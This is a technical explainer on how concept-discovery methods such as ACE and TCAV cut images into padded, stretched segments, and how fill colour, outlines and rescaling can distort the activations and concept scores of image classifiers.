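# Out-of-distribution artifacts from image segments in concept discovery for image classifiers

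## How image segments are turned into concepts

Concept discovery methods aim to explain how a trained image classifier, a neural network that scores an image for each of a fixed set of classes such as "zebra" or "police van", reaches its decisions. They look for visual patterns that recur across images of a class, such as stripes, tyres or a police logo, and estimate how much each pattern affects the class score. Several of these methods cut photographs into pieces and run the network on each piece as though it were a whole photograph. The pieces look unlike anything in the network's training data, so part of what the methods measure may come from the cutting.

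Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, colour each pixel of an image by its importance. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, so that they could work out whether a network relied on the caption or on the rest of the picture. When they showed saliency maps to 50 people, the participants identified the right answer 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A saliency map marks a place in the image but doesn't show what about that place mattered, and concepts are meant to provide that information.

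### From pixels to class scores

Most research on concept discovery concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. Each layer outputs a feature map, a grid with a list of numbers, called activations, at every position. From layer to layer, the grid shrinks and the lists grow longer. In the Inception design of *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), an input of 299×299 pixels with three colour values each becomes a 35×35 grid with 288 activations per position, later 17×17 with 768, and finally 8×8 with 2,048. A pooling step averages over the 64 remaining positions to produce one vector of 2,048 numbers. A final linear layer turns that vector into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

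Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote this last stage out in a form that matters for everything below. Let f(k, p) be the activation of channel k at grid position p, and w(c, k) the weight that links channel k to class c. Leaving aside constants,

logit(c) = Σₖ w(c, k) · Σₚ f(k, p) = Σₚ Σₖ w(c, k) · f(k, p)

The class score is a sum of contributions from every position on the grid, regardless of what the position covers. If three quarters of the input is grey, the positions over the grey still contribute to the score.

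Each position on the final grid also draws on much more of the image than its own small square. The area of the input that can influence it is its receptive field. For a simple chain of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of that area as

r = 1 + Σₗ (kernel width of layer l − 1) · (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

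where the stride is the number of positions the kernel moves between one output and the next. Two layers with 3×3 kernels and a stride of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. With a stride of 2 in the first layer, the second layer's term doubles and the width rises to 7. Real networks have dozens of layers, and the widths become very large: the *receptive field* library that accompanies the article lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a common CNN whose usual input is only 224 pixels wide.

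That figure overstates the mixing, because some pixels influence the output more than others. A pixel near the centre of the receptive field reaches the output along many more paths than one near the edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) proved under simplifying assumptions that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so only a fraction of the receptive field has much effect. The activations at the position of a car's tyre therefore depend more on the tyre and its near surroundings than on the far side of the picture.

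The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches, for example of 16×16 pixels, and maps each patch to a vector called a token. At that size, a 224×224-pixel image gives 14×14 = 196 tokens. The network adds learned position information to each token, puts an extra classification token in front, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention, in which every token can use information from every other. It computes the class scores from the final state of the classification token.

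Because a transformer's input is a list of tokens, some of them can be left out, which has no direct equivalent in an ordinary CNN. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, give this as part of the reason transformers react less to hidden regions. However, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, warn that naively dropping or zeroing tokens disrupts the attention structure the network has learned and makes its activations unstable.

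### Segments, superpixels and concepts

A segment is a connected region of an image that a segmentation algorithm has marked off. A superpixel is a small segment of similar pixels. *Superpixels* (2016), a comparison of 28 superpixel algorithms, lists the usual requirements, including that superpixels be connected and follow the visible boundaries in the image, and that the user can control how many there are.

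A popular algorithm is SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), which represents every pixel with five numbers, three for colour and two for position. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes how SLIC spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image, then repeatedly assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in colour and position combined and moves each centre to the mean of its pixels. These steps do not take objects into account, so a shadow across a white van can split the door in two, and a dark tyre on dark asphalt can end up in one superpixel with the road. Later methods often instead use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large neural network for segmentation whose regions follow objects and their parts more closely.

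In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) decline to define "concept" precisely but list three requirements: each example should mean something on its own, the examples should resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts, and the concept should be necessary for correctly predicting the class. In practice, a concept is a visual pattern shared by many images, and a method represents it either by a set of example segments or by a direction or subspace in activation space (the space in which each activation is one coordinate). Grobrügge and colleagues add that the pattern should be one the model has learned. This condition is easy to overlook because a person who looks at forty cut-out tyres will recognise tyres, but that tells us little about which features of the cut-outs produced the network's activations.

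### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues introduced the standard way to score a concept, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The method runs the network on a set of images that show the concept, such as striped things, and on a comparison set of random images. It records the activations at a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier on them to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept side.

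Now take an image x of the class under study. Write f(x) for its activations at the chosen layer and h for the class logit as a function of those activations. The sensitivity of the class to the concept at x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move a little way along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which that rate is positive:

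TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

Suppose the layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph, the gradient of the zebra logit is (2, −1), so S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the photograph counts as positive. For another, the gradient is (0.5, −1), so S = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and it does not count. If 40 of 50 zebra photographs are positive, the score is 40/50 = 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S, so 40 photographs with barely positive values give the same 0.8 as 40 with strongly positive values.

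Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images. They keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5 in a t-test. They also checked the method on the networks trained with captions, where they knew roughly what each network relied on, and the TCAV scores closely matched this.

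This is decent evidence for TCAV when the concept examples are images of normal size and composition. It applies to cut-out segments only if the network responds to a segment much as it does to the same pattern in a photograph. A linear classifier will use whatever separates its two sets. If all the concept examples have grey borders and none of the comparison images do, v may point partly towards "grey border". Repeating the runs would do little to prevent this, since the border would appear in all 500.

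### Cut, embed, group, score

TCAV depends on a person to choose the concepts and collect the examples. Ghorbani and colleagues automated that work in a method called ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), and most of its successors keep to the same plan:

1. Cut: take a few dozen or a few hundred images of a class and divide each into segments.
2. Embed: run the network on each segment and record the activations at a chosen layer.
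3. Group: cluster the segments whose activations lie close together. Each cluster that survives some filtering is a candidate concept.
4. Score: estimate how much each concept matters for the class, for instance with TCAV.

The problem arises at the embedding step. The network takes a full rectangular image of the size it was trained on, but a segment is small and irregular, so the area around it has to be filled with something. The resulting input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs systematically from the training data. The network still outputs activations for it, but these don't show whether they resemble the activations that the same tyre or stripe produces in an ordinary photograph.

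These activations determine both which segments are clustered together and the vector v. The gradient in the TCAV formula is less affected by the cutting, because it comes from whole, unaltered images of the class. Cutting out segments can therefore produce a cluster whose members share the shape of their padding more than a visual pattern. It can also change the direction of v for a cluster that looks sensible.

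This matters because people who rely on the explanation will usually act on it. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) describes a factory where a CNN sorts metal castings and an expert checks which concepts it uses to reject a part. If the important concepts show the background rather than defects such as pinholes, the expert changes the training data. Padding could inflate a concept's score and lead the expert to correct a bias the network does not have, or deflate the score and hide a real bias, so that a faulty brake disc might pass inspection. Kim and colleagues showed a doctor that a network grading diabetic eye disease gave weight to a type of aneurysm in mild cases, where it does not belong. She said she would like to tell the model to de-emphasise it, but such advice is reliable only if the concept's score is accurate.

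### What changes when a segment is made to fit

The fill colour, outline, scale and aspect ratio, and surrounding context can all change when a segment is turned into an input image. For example, a photograph of 299×299 pixels might contain an elliptical tyre 60 pixels wide and 40 high. A method could cut out the tyre's bounding box, paint the corners grey and enlarge the box to the full input size.

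A fill colour now covers the corners, which make up about 21% of the new image. A thin diagonal segment, such as a lamp post or a zebra's leg, would leave far more of its box to fill. Grey or black could be used to mark these areas as empty, but Grobrügge and colleagues point out that many such colours are not truly neutral for a network and can bias its predictions.

Filling the area around the tyre with grey creates a sharp outline that was not in the photograph. Elisha and colleagues write that filling with zeros or with a colour creates artifacts at this boundary that contaminate a CNN's activations. The outline can also carry information. For example, cutting a bird out of the sky leaves a bird-shaped hole in the sky segment.

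Enlarging the segment changes its scale and aspect ratio. The tyre grows about 5 times in width and 7.5 times in height, so it becomes a circle, and a groove two pixels across becomes a band of ten or fifteen pixels. For some classifiers, this changes what the segment means. In the castings studied by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, for example, the size of a hole can determine whether it is a defect.

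Finally, the segment loses its surrounding context. The tyre no longer sits under a car or on a road, but a network trained on whole photographs has always had such cues within its receptive fields. Superpixels make this loss worse in one respect, because they tend to end exactly at edges, so each piece keeps only one side of the edge. Posada-Moreno and colleagues also note this.

It is hard to undo one of these four changes without making another worse. Masking in place keeps the tyre at its original position and size, which preserves scale and aspect ratio, but the tyre covers only 2% of the photograph, and with a plain fill colour the other 98% would be blank. A rectangular crop needs no fill but includes bits of road and bodywork. Feature-level cropping runs the network on the untouched photograph and selects the activations under the tyre, but those activations also reflect pixels outside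 it. ACE pads each segment with grey and stretches it to full size, which makes all four changes.

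## ACE: superpixels padded with grey and stretched to full size

ACE was the first method to extract concepts from a trained classifier automatically, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods. It stretches every segment to fill the whole input, which removes most differences in position and size. The aim is to group all wheels, for example, into the same concept, wherever they appear in a photograph and however large they are. *Automating interpretability* (Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim, 2019), an early version of the ACE paper, shows two car windows that the method grouped together although one is twice as large as the other.

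"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" tests ACE on Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The test uses 100 of these classes, picked at random.

### From 50 photographs to a ranked list

For each class, ACE takes 50 training images and runs SLIC on each three times, with targets of 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. This gives up to 145 segments per image, or 7,250 per class. The coarse setting tends to capture objects and large parts, and the finer settings capture textures and colours. Some segments nearly coincide, so ACE compares them by Jaccard similarity (the area two segments share divided by the area they cover together) and discards duplicates.

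Next, ACE cuts out each segment's bounding box, fills the part of the box outside the segment with grey and resizes the result to 299×299 pixels, regardless of its proportions. The grey has the value 117.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Preprocessing turns this into zero, the closest input to "no signal" that the first layer can receive. The padding can still produce nonzero activations, because layers add learned constants and any kernel that straddles the segment's edge covers a sharp change in colour.

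ACE runs the network on each of these images and records the activations at "mixed_8", a late layer where the feature map has shrunk to 8×8 positions. It then uses k-means to sort the segments into 25 clusters by their activations, much as SLIC groups pixels, but without considering position in the photograph. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, about one in seven.

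A cluster counts as a concept if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its segments come from more than half of the 50 images, as with the ball in basketball photographs;
- they come from at least a quarter of the images and number more than 40, as with players' hands;
- they come from more than a tenth of the images and number more than 80, as with a crowd, which fills a few photographs and breaks into many pieces.

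The sizes must refer to clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster can exceed 40. Finally, ACE computes a TCAV score for each concept on fresh images of the class and drops concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from those of random images.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) criticises this procedure for how many hand-set rules it has and for using SLIC, which draws segment boundaries without using the network. As a result, a segment may not correspond to anything the network treats as a unit.

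### One superpixel in numbers

A 299×299 image has 89,401 pixels, so if it is cut into 50 segments, the average segment has about 1,788 pixels. Suppose a segment of that size lies on a zebra's flank and has a bounding box 80 pixels wide and 40 high. The box contains 3,200 pixels, so the segment fills 56% of it and grey fills the other 44%.

Resizing stretches the width by 299/80 = 3.7 and the height by 299/40 = 7.5. A vertical stripe four pixels wide becomes 15 pixels wide, while a horizontal stripe of the same thickness becomes 30 pixels thick. A stripe that ran at 45 degrees now rises at about 63 degrees. In a neighbouring segment half as wide as it is tall, the same stripe would flatten to about 27 degrees. The enlargement also spreads 3,200 original pixels over 89,401, about 28 for each original, and interpolation fills the gaps smoothly, so the result lacks the fine grain of a photograph.

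How much a segment grows depends on which of the SLIC settings produced it. For a segment that happened to be exactly square, with no grey at all, the figures would be:

| Segments per image | Average pixels per segment | Side of the square, in pixels | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5,960 | 77 | 3.9 times |
| 50 | 1,788 | 42 | 7.1 times |
| 80 | 1,118 | 33 | 8.9 times |

Zebra stripes of one width can therefore reach the network at several widths.

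There is still a good argument for padding and stretching the segment, which is that it makes the signal from the zebra much stronger. The drawbacks are distorted stripes and a large grey margin. Left in place, the segment on the zebra's flank would cover 2% of the image, or 1.3 of the 64 positions on the 8×8 grid of "mixed_8", where each position corresponds to a square of about 37×37 input pixels. After padding and stretching, the segment covers about 36 positions and the grey about 28.

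### How padding could shape the clusters

ACE relies on the assumption that segments with similar activations look alike. Grey can interfere with this, and a simplified model shows how.

Let g be the share of the padded image that is grey. Let c be the average activations over the positions that show the segment, and b the average over the grey positions. If positions did not influence one another, the average over the whole grid would be

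a = (1 − g) · c + g · b

The difference between two segments with the same share of grey but different content is (1 − g) · (c₁ − c₂). In the worked example, g is 0.44, so the padding shrinks the difference in content to 56% of its size. If two segments have the same content but different shares of grey, the difference is (g₂ − g₁) · (c − b). This difference comes only from the padding and grows with the gap between the two shares.

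In a made-up example, a layer has only two activations, with values (4, 1) for tyre, (3, 1) for asphalt and (0, 5) for grey. A tyre segment with 10% grey averages (3.6, 1.4). A thin tyre segment with 60% grey averages (1.6, 3.4), and a thin strip of asphalt with 60% grey averages (1.2, 3.4). The thin tyre segment is 0.4 away from the asphalt and 2.8 away from the first tyre segment, so k-means would tend to put it with the asphalt.

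Real layers do mix information between positions, and the activations for grey may not lie so far from the rest. But averaging over positions reduces the effect of the grey. Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe ACE as flattening the feature map instead, which gives every channel at every position its own coordinate, so the location of the grey matters as well as its amount. Two diagonal strips of fur, one leaning left and the other right, have the same share of grey but in different corners, and this alone pushes their activations apart.

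In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) applied ACE to microscope images of skin tissue without enlarging the segments. When they clustered activations from convolutional layers, ACE grouped the segments by their position in the image, and the concepts were meaningless. They switched to a later, fully connected layer, whose activations have no grid positions.

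The share of grey probably also depends on what the superpixel shows. On a lawn, where all colours are similar, SLIC groups pixels mainly by position, so the superpixels are compact. Along a bird's leg or neck, it groups them mainly by colour, so the superpixels are thin and ragged and need more padding. Parts of objects would then contain more grey than backgrounds. If padding affects the clusters, it could reinforce a division between object and background that looks sensible to a person.

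### How padding could shape the scores

A concept activation vector trained on padded, stretched segments can encode the padding if the comparison images have none, so ACE's choice of comparison images matters a great deal.

*Automating interpretability* mentions only random images for the comparison sets. In the instructions for the published code, *ACE*, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) ask the user to supply folders of up to 500 randomly selected images from the dataset, and mention no cutting or padding. Posada-Moreno and colleagues also describe ACE's comparison sets as complete images. They call the comparison flawed because it risks testing the importance of the transformations applied to the segments instead of that of the concept.

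To see what could go wrong, suppose that padding and stretching add the same shift p to the activations of every example. Write c̄ for the average activations that the examples would have without the shift, and r̄ for the average of the comparison images. The simplest linear classifier points from one average to the other:

v ∝ (c̄ − r̄) + p

The sensitivity of the class to the concept at an image x is then proportional to

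∇h(f(x)) · (c̄ − r̄) + ∇h(f(x)) · p

The first term depends on the content of the segments, and the second only on how ACE prepared them. Suppose the content term for one zebra photograph is 0.3 and the padding term is −0.5. The sum is −0.2, so the photograph counts against the concept even though its content term is positive. Because the TCAV score uses only the sign, a modest shift can change the result for every photograph whose content term is close to zero. If the comparison images were random segments with the same padding and stretching, p would appear in both averages and cancel out.

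The significance test does not detect this, since every run with the concept's examples includes the same padding. The test's baseline comes from vectors computed with random images in place of those examples. If the random images are whole photographs, as the code's instructions indicate, the baseline contains no padding.

This argument is based on the method's design rather than on measurements. One could test it directly by giving ACE a false concept made of padded segments drawn at random from many classes. If the false concept passed the significance test, the padding would be the most likely reason.

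Padding cannot be the only thing ACE's published scores measure. A shift common to all segments would push every concept of a class in the same direction, but the scores within a class differ a lot. For police vans, the lettering scored high and the asphalt did not. For the European gallinule, a water bird, Ghorbani and colleagues report 0.73 for grass and 0.46 for parts of the bird.

For the gallinule, the paper concludes that the network relies on the background more than on the bird, and suggests training it on more varied backgrounds. This may well be right. But if segments of grass are compact and segments of bird are ragged, the size of p differs between the two concepts, and the scores alone can't show whether that difference causes some of the gap between 0.73 and 0.46.

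### The evidence in ACE's favour

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged that resizing might introduce noise in some settings, but considered ImageNet classifiers fairly robust to changes in scale and aspect ratio. For aspect ratio, they relied on Dabkowski and Gal (2017), who also resized pieces of images without preserving their proportions in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*.

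That is thin support, because Dabkowski and Gal remark only that the resizing "seems to work well in practice", and they were resizing something different. To judge a saliency map, they cropped the image to the smallest rectangle that contained the whole highlighted region and checked whether the classifier still recognised the object. The crop contained only real pixels. They chose it because masks can create misleading evidence. If a region is painted green, for example, the network may take it for grass and raise the probability of "giraffe". Their crops were probably larger as well. To avoid instability, their metric treats every crop below 5% of the image as if it were 5%, while the bounding box on the zebra's flank covers 3.6%. Their remark may therefore support the stretching, but not the grey padding.

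The experiments on ACE itself are more informative. In an intruder test, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people six images at a time and asked which one did not belong. Fifteen questions used concepts that ACE had discovered, and fifteen used concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. Participants got 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the others right. They were also asked to describe sets of segments in a single word. On average, 56% of participants chose the most common word for a set, and 77% chose one of the two most common.

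If ACE had grouped segments mainly by their outlines, a typical concept would have mixed thin strips of grass, fur and sky, and the participants would have struggled. The test results therefore make a gross failure of the clustering unlikely. They would not reveal a subtler failure, in which padding splits a single pattern into several clusters that each look coherent. ACE does sometimes produce near-duplicates. For one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as separate concepts with similarly high scores, and the paper leaves open whether the network represents them differently. The participants also judged only the pictures, so their answers don't show whether the TCAV scores were right.

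The ACE paper tested the concept scores by adding and removing concepts. It assigned each segment of a test image to the nearest concept in activation space, then revealed or deleted segments in order of their concepts' scores. With only the five highest-scoring concepts visible, the network reached about 90% of its original accuracy, compared with about 20% for the five lowest. Deleting the top five made the network misclassify more than 60% of the images it had originally classified correctly. A random order gave results between the two extremes.

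Every one of these partly blank images has artificial edges, whichever concepts are visible, so the large gap between top and bottom concepts is hard to explain by edges alone. The gap suggests that the ranking contains real information about the network. But the check is coarse, because it compares the five best concepts with the five worst. A padding effect that moved a concept from second place to fourth would barely change the result. The visible part of each image was also measured in concepts rather than pixels, so if the top concepts covered more of each image than the bottom ones, some of the gap would reflect area. Finally, partly blanked images are themselves out-of-distribution, which makes accuracy on them an imperfect measure.

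One experiment tested whether the network could still recognise a class from segments of its top concepts, scattered at random over a blank image. On average, it recognised the class in 39.6% of these images, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. With segments from the five lowest-scoring concepts, the figure was 1%. The success rate exceeded 80% for zebra, leopard and drilling platform, but was close to zero for police van, rickshaw and bullet train, presumably because the network relies on the overall shape of the vehicle.

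The 39.6% is a best case, because it comes from the most successful of the different numbers of top concepts tried for each class. It still shows that cutting out a segment and surrounding it with a blank area does not destroy the evidence in it, at least for classes with a distinctive texture. For example, the network can still classify a patch of zebra skin as zebra despite its artificial outline. This supports ACE's embedding step but does not establish that the activations are free of artifacts. An image can keep enough stripes to be labelled "zebra" while the blank area shifts its activations. The label is correct as long as the zebra logit is higher than the other 999, whereas k-means and the concept activation vector use the activations themselves.

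Clusters that made no sense to the authors were rare, and none was among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes. This also counts in ACE's favor, because if padding alone produced clusters and then inflated their scores, some of these senseless clusters should have ranked in the top five.

Later critics have mostly restated the objection. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows ACE's concepts for three classes beside those of a later method and warns that the fill value can bias ACE's results. *FACE* (2025) mentions artifacts at superpixel boundaries and reports lower deletion and insertion results for ACE than for later methods, but those methods differ from ACE in many ways besides padding.

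### Planted biases and grey outlines in skin tissue

A stricter test gives a network a known fault and checks whether ACE finds it. Sauter and colleagues did this in histopathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. They trained five small CNNs with the same architecture on 256×256-pixel tiles from slides of skin cancer, and planted a different bias in each of four.

In one case, the melanoma tiles and the tiles of other cancers came from two collections with different staining, and the colours were not corrected. The network reached 100% accuracy, and ACE returned a single significant concept, whose segments all came from the same collection. In another case, the training data excluded slides that showed the reticular dermis, a deep layer of the skin. ACE then found five significant concepts for healthy tissue and one for cancer, compared with one and four for a network without the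 bias. However, a network trained on too few tumour tiles produced a similar pattern, so ACE showed that something was wrong without identifying which bias was responsible.

The test with the clearest right answer used a network whose cancer tiles all had a small red square in the upper left corner. This network also reached 100% accuracy, and a saliency map highlighted the square. ACE produced a cluster in which every segment showed the square, so the clustering step worked well.

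The red square scored 0.44 for cancer, with a standard deviation of 0.50 over repeated runs, and failed the significance test, whereas four other concepts scored 1.0. A score between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if nearly every run ends close to 0 or 1, so the square appeared to favour cancer in almost all images in some runs and in almost none in others. A pathologist who looks only at concepts with significant scores will miss the planted square, even though it is obvious to anyone looking through the clusters.

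The paper counts this bias as detected, which is fair if someone inspects every cluster. Padding is not an obvious cause of the unstable score, because the researchers had already changed the training to deal with a problem caused by the grey fill.

That earlier problem is the most direct evidence of an artifact in ACE. When Sauter and colleagues first filled the area around the segments with grey, as ACE prescribes, their networks responded to the superpixel's outline as if it were a feature of cancer. When they applied a saliency method to the segments, it highlighted the outline instead of the tissue. The concepts looked random or meaningless, and the grey areas led to TCAV scores that favoured the wrong class.

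The effects disappeared in networks trained with random cutout, which covers random parts of the training images with a plain colour, in this case grey with a value of 127. Grey patches were a normal part of these networks' training data and carried no information about the class. This fits the explanation that the effects came from showing the original networks something unfamiliar.

It is less clear how far this finding applies to the original ACE. The paper describes the failure in words and shows one set of example images, but it does not measure how often the failure occurred. Its networks were small, trained from scratch and limited to two classes, so a smooth outline may have resembled a cell or some other sign of cancer, a confusion with no counterpart among 1,000 classes of everyday objects. The study also kept the segments at their original size, because cell size matters in diagnosis.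 If a tile were cut into 50 segments and all but one replaced with grey, the tissue would fill about 2% of the input, whereas ACE's enlargement raised the share to 56% in the zebra example. Grey padding probably affects ACE on Inception-V3 less than it affected these networks, but ACE's stretching adds distortion that this study avoided.

Cutout can only be applied during training, so it cannot help explain an existing network. Retraining with cutout produces a different network, which may not use the same concepts as the original. Sauter and colleagues acknowledge that their version of ACE is limited to models trained with cutout, and they call for a way to prevent the outline from being mistaken for a feature in models that are already trained.

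## Blanked-out images: how classifiers respond to missing regions

Grey fill misled the small, two-class networks that Sauter and colleagues trained on skin tissue, and larger classifiers of everyday photographs have a similar weakness. The best-known evidence comes from experiments outside concept discovery that hide parts of a photograph and track the network's prediction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Missingness bias is the error that arises when a network treats the replacement for a removed region as content.

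### Removing patches from photographs

Jain and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, divided each into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and removed the patches step by step. They compared ResNet-50, a CNN with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. Both networks were trained on ordinary photographs, altered only by random crops and flips, so neither had seen images with missing patches. The researchers blacked out the removed patches for the ResNet and deleted the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

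If a prediction changes after a dog's face is blacked out, the network may just have lost the evidence it needed. To separate this from the effect of the black patches themselves, the researchers removed patches in three orders: random, most salient first and least salient first. They ranked the patches for both networks using a standard ResNet-50's saliency map. The least salient patches mostly show background, so removing them first should not change the prediction until many are gone.

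The ResNet's predictions changed quickly regardless of the order in which patches were removed, while the transformer kept most of its predictions even after large parts of the image were gone. In one example from Jain and colleagues, both networks correctly labelled an intact photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 changed its label to "crossword puzzle" when random patches were blacked out, "jigsaw puzzle" when the least salient ones were, and "cliff dwelling" when the most salient ones were. The transformer kept "flatworm" in the first two cases and switched to "sea slug" in the third, a reasonable label for what was left of the image.

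The ResNet also made the same few errors on many different photographs. The paper measures this with the entropy of the predicted classes,

H = −Σ_c p(c) · ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of images that the network assigns to class c. Predictions spread evenly over 1,000 classes give ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, and predictions spread evenly over only ten give ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The transformer's entropy stayed high. The ResNet's fell steeply, and with half of each image black, its favourite classes included maze, crossword puzzle, toilet tissue, jigsaw puzzle and window screen. Lost information would lower accuracy, but it doesn't explain why so many unrelated photographs should come out as mazes.

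Jain and colleagues plot the share of unchanged predictions rather than accuracy. An earlier paper, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), reports accuracy. With half of the patches set to zero, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the validation images correctly, the rate expected from guessing. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, classified 70% correctly. It also received the black patches, so deleting tokens does not explain all of the transformers' advantage.

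Several side experiments by Jain and colleagues bear directly on ACE. They also found the bias in Inception-V3, the network on which Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE, and in ResNet-50 when they removed 50 SLIC superpixels per image instead of square patches. Filling the holes with random colours or the dataset's mean colour gave much the same results as black. The mean colour, like ACE's grey, is near zero after preprocessing. Blurring the removed regions reduced the bias, but blurred regions still leak information. The researchers could roughly tell an image's label even when the whole image was blurred.

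### Why a blank patch counts as content

A CNN performs the same calculation at every position and has no way to mark a position as absent. Blank positions still feed into the sum that makes up the class score, and the border of the blank area can produce a stronger signal than the picture. For example, if a row of fur pixels with brightness 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 is followed by two black pixels, a kernel with weights (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and outputs −0.1, 0.1, −0.6 and 0. The −0.6 comes from the artificial border and is six times as strong as either response to the fur.

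Later layers combine such responses into larger patterns. In ordinary photographs, dark squares with straight edges and right angles are good evidence of a crossword puzzle. The softmax then divides all the probability among 1,000 classes, none of which represents an image with a missing part.

No single fill colour blends into every image, because one that blends into dark fur stands out against snow. The size of the holes should still matter, because twelve scattered 16-pixel patches cover about as much area as one 56-pixel patch but have more than three times as much edge. Jain and colleagues found a weaker bias with very large patches, which fits this account.

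### Dropping tokens instead of painting over them

A transformer offers a way to remove a region without putting anything in its place:

1. Turn all the patches into tokens with their positions, as usual.
2. Delete the tokens of the removed patches. The others keep their original positions, so a patch from the top left corner still counts as one.
3. Pass the shorter list, together with the classification token, through the self-attention layers and compute the class scores.

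In self-attention, each token collects information from the others in proportion to a weight. If s(j) is the relevance score of token j, its weight is

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σₖ exp(s(k))

Suppose 98 visible tokens each have a score of 1 and 98 black tokens each have a score of 0. The black tokens together still receive 1/(1 + e), or 27%, of the weight. Deleting them removes them from the sum, so the visible tokens share all the weight.

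Dropping the missing patches from a transformer's input removes the fill colour, because no fill pixel enters the network. It also removes the artificial outline, because the network turns each patch into a token separately, so no kernel straddles the border between a visible patch and a missing one. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023), which adapts the idea to CNNs under the name layer masking, describes such a transformer as completely insensitive to fill colour and mask shape. The claim about mask shape is a little too strong, since the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal where the gaps are.

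Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S on images with blacked-out patches. It did much better than the ResNet on all their measures, and dropping the tokens for those patches improved its results further.

The main drawback is that only whole patches can be dropped, while segments have irregular borders. When a border ran through a patch, Jain and colleagues dropped the whole token. This matters little when removing one superpixel and keeping the rest, but it is a serious problem when keeping one segment and removing everything else. The tyre from the earlier example, 60 by 40 pixels in a 299-pixel photograph, shrinks to about 45 by 30 pixels in a 224-pixel input, so at most two 16-pixel patches fit entirely inside it. A lamp post less than 16 pixels wide would leave no tokens. Keeping the border patches instead brings back either some of the surroundings or some fill.

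### What the bias did to explanations

LIME explains a classifier's prediction by hiding random combinations of an image's regions and fitting a linear model that predicts the class score from which regions are visible. Each region's weight in the linear model is used as its importance. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 combinations per image and eight colours for filling the hidden regions, then compared the top-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the rankings for two colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would. The photograph and the network were the same each time, so the fill colour largely determined which regions LIME ranked as important.

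The transformer's rankings agreed perfectly, but only because dropped tokens have no colour to vary. A second, more informative test removes the top-ranked regions and checks how fast the prediction changes. On the ResNet, its own LIME ranking, the ranking for a ResNet with a different random seed and the ranking for the transformer all did about as well as a random one. On the transformer, its own ranking changed predictions fastest.

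Blank areas are less of a problem for ACE than for LIME at the scoring step, because ACE's gradients come from whole photographs. The more relevant measure for ACE is how far blank areas shift the activations of the padded segments.

### How far the activations move

Naseer and colleagues measured such a shift directly by running networks on intact and partly blackened versions of the ImageNet validation images. They computed the correlation between the two sets of final features, taken just before the class scores. A correlation of 1 means the features rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

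| Network | 25% of patches black | 50% black | 75% black |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| T2T-24 (transformer) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

With only a quarter of the image blacked out, ResNet-50's features had already lost most of their resemblance to the originals. Not all of that change is an artifact, because the missing patches contained real content. But the transformers' features kept most of their resemblance with just as much of the image missing, so the remaining patches must have held plenty of usable evidence. The correlations are also a poor measure of the shift's direction and of its size in the units that k-means uses. The correlation formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so a uniform shift in all the features would leave the result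 unchanged.

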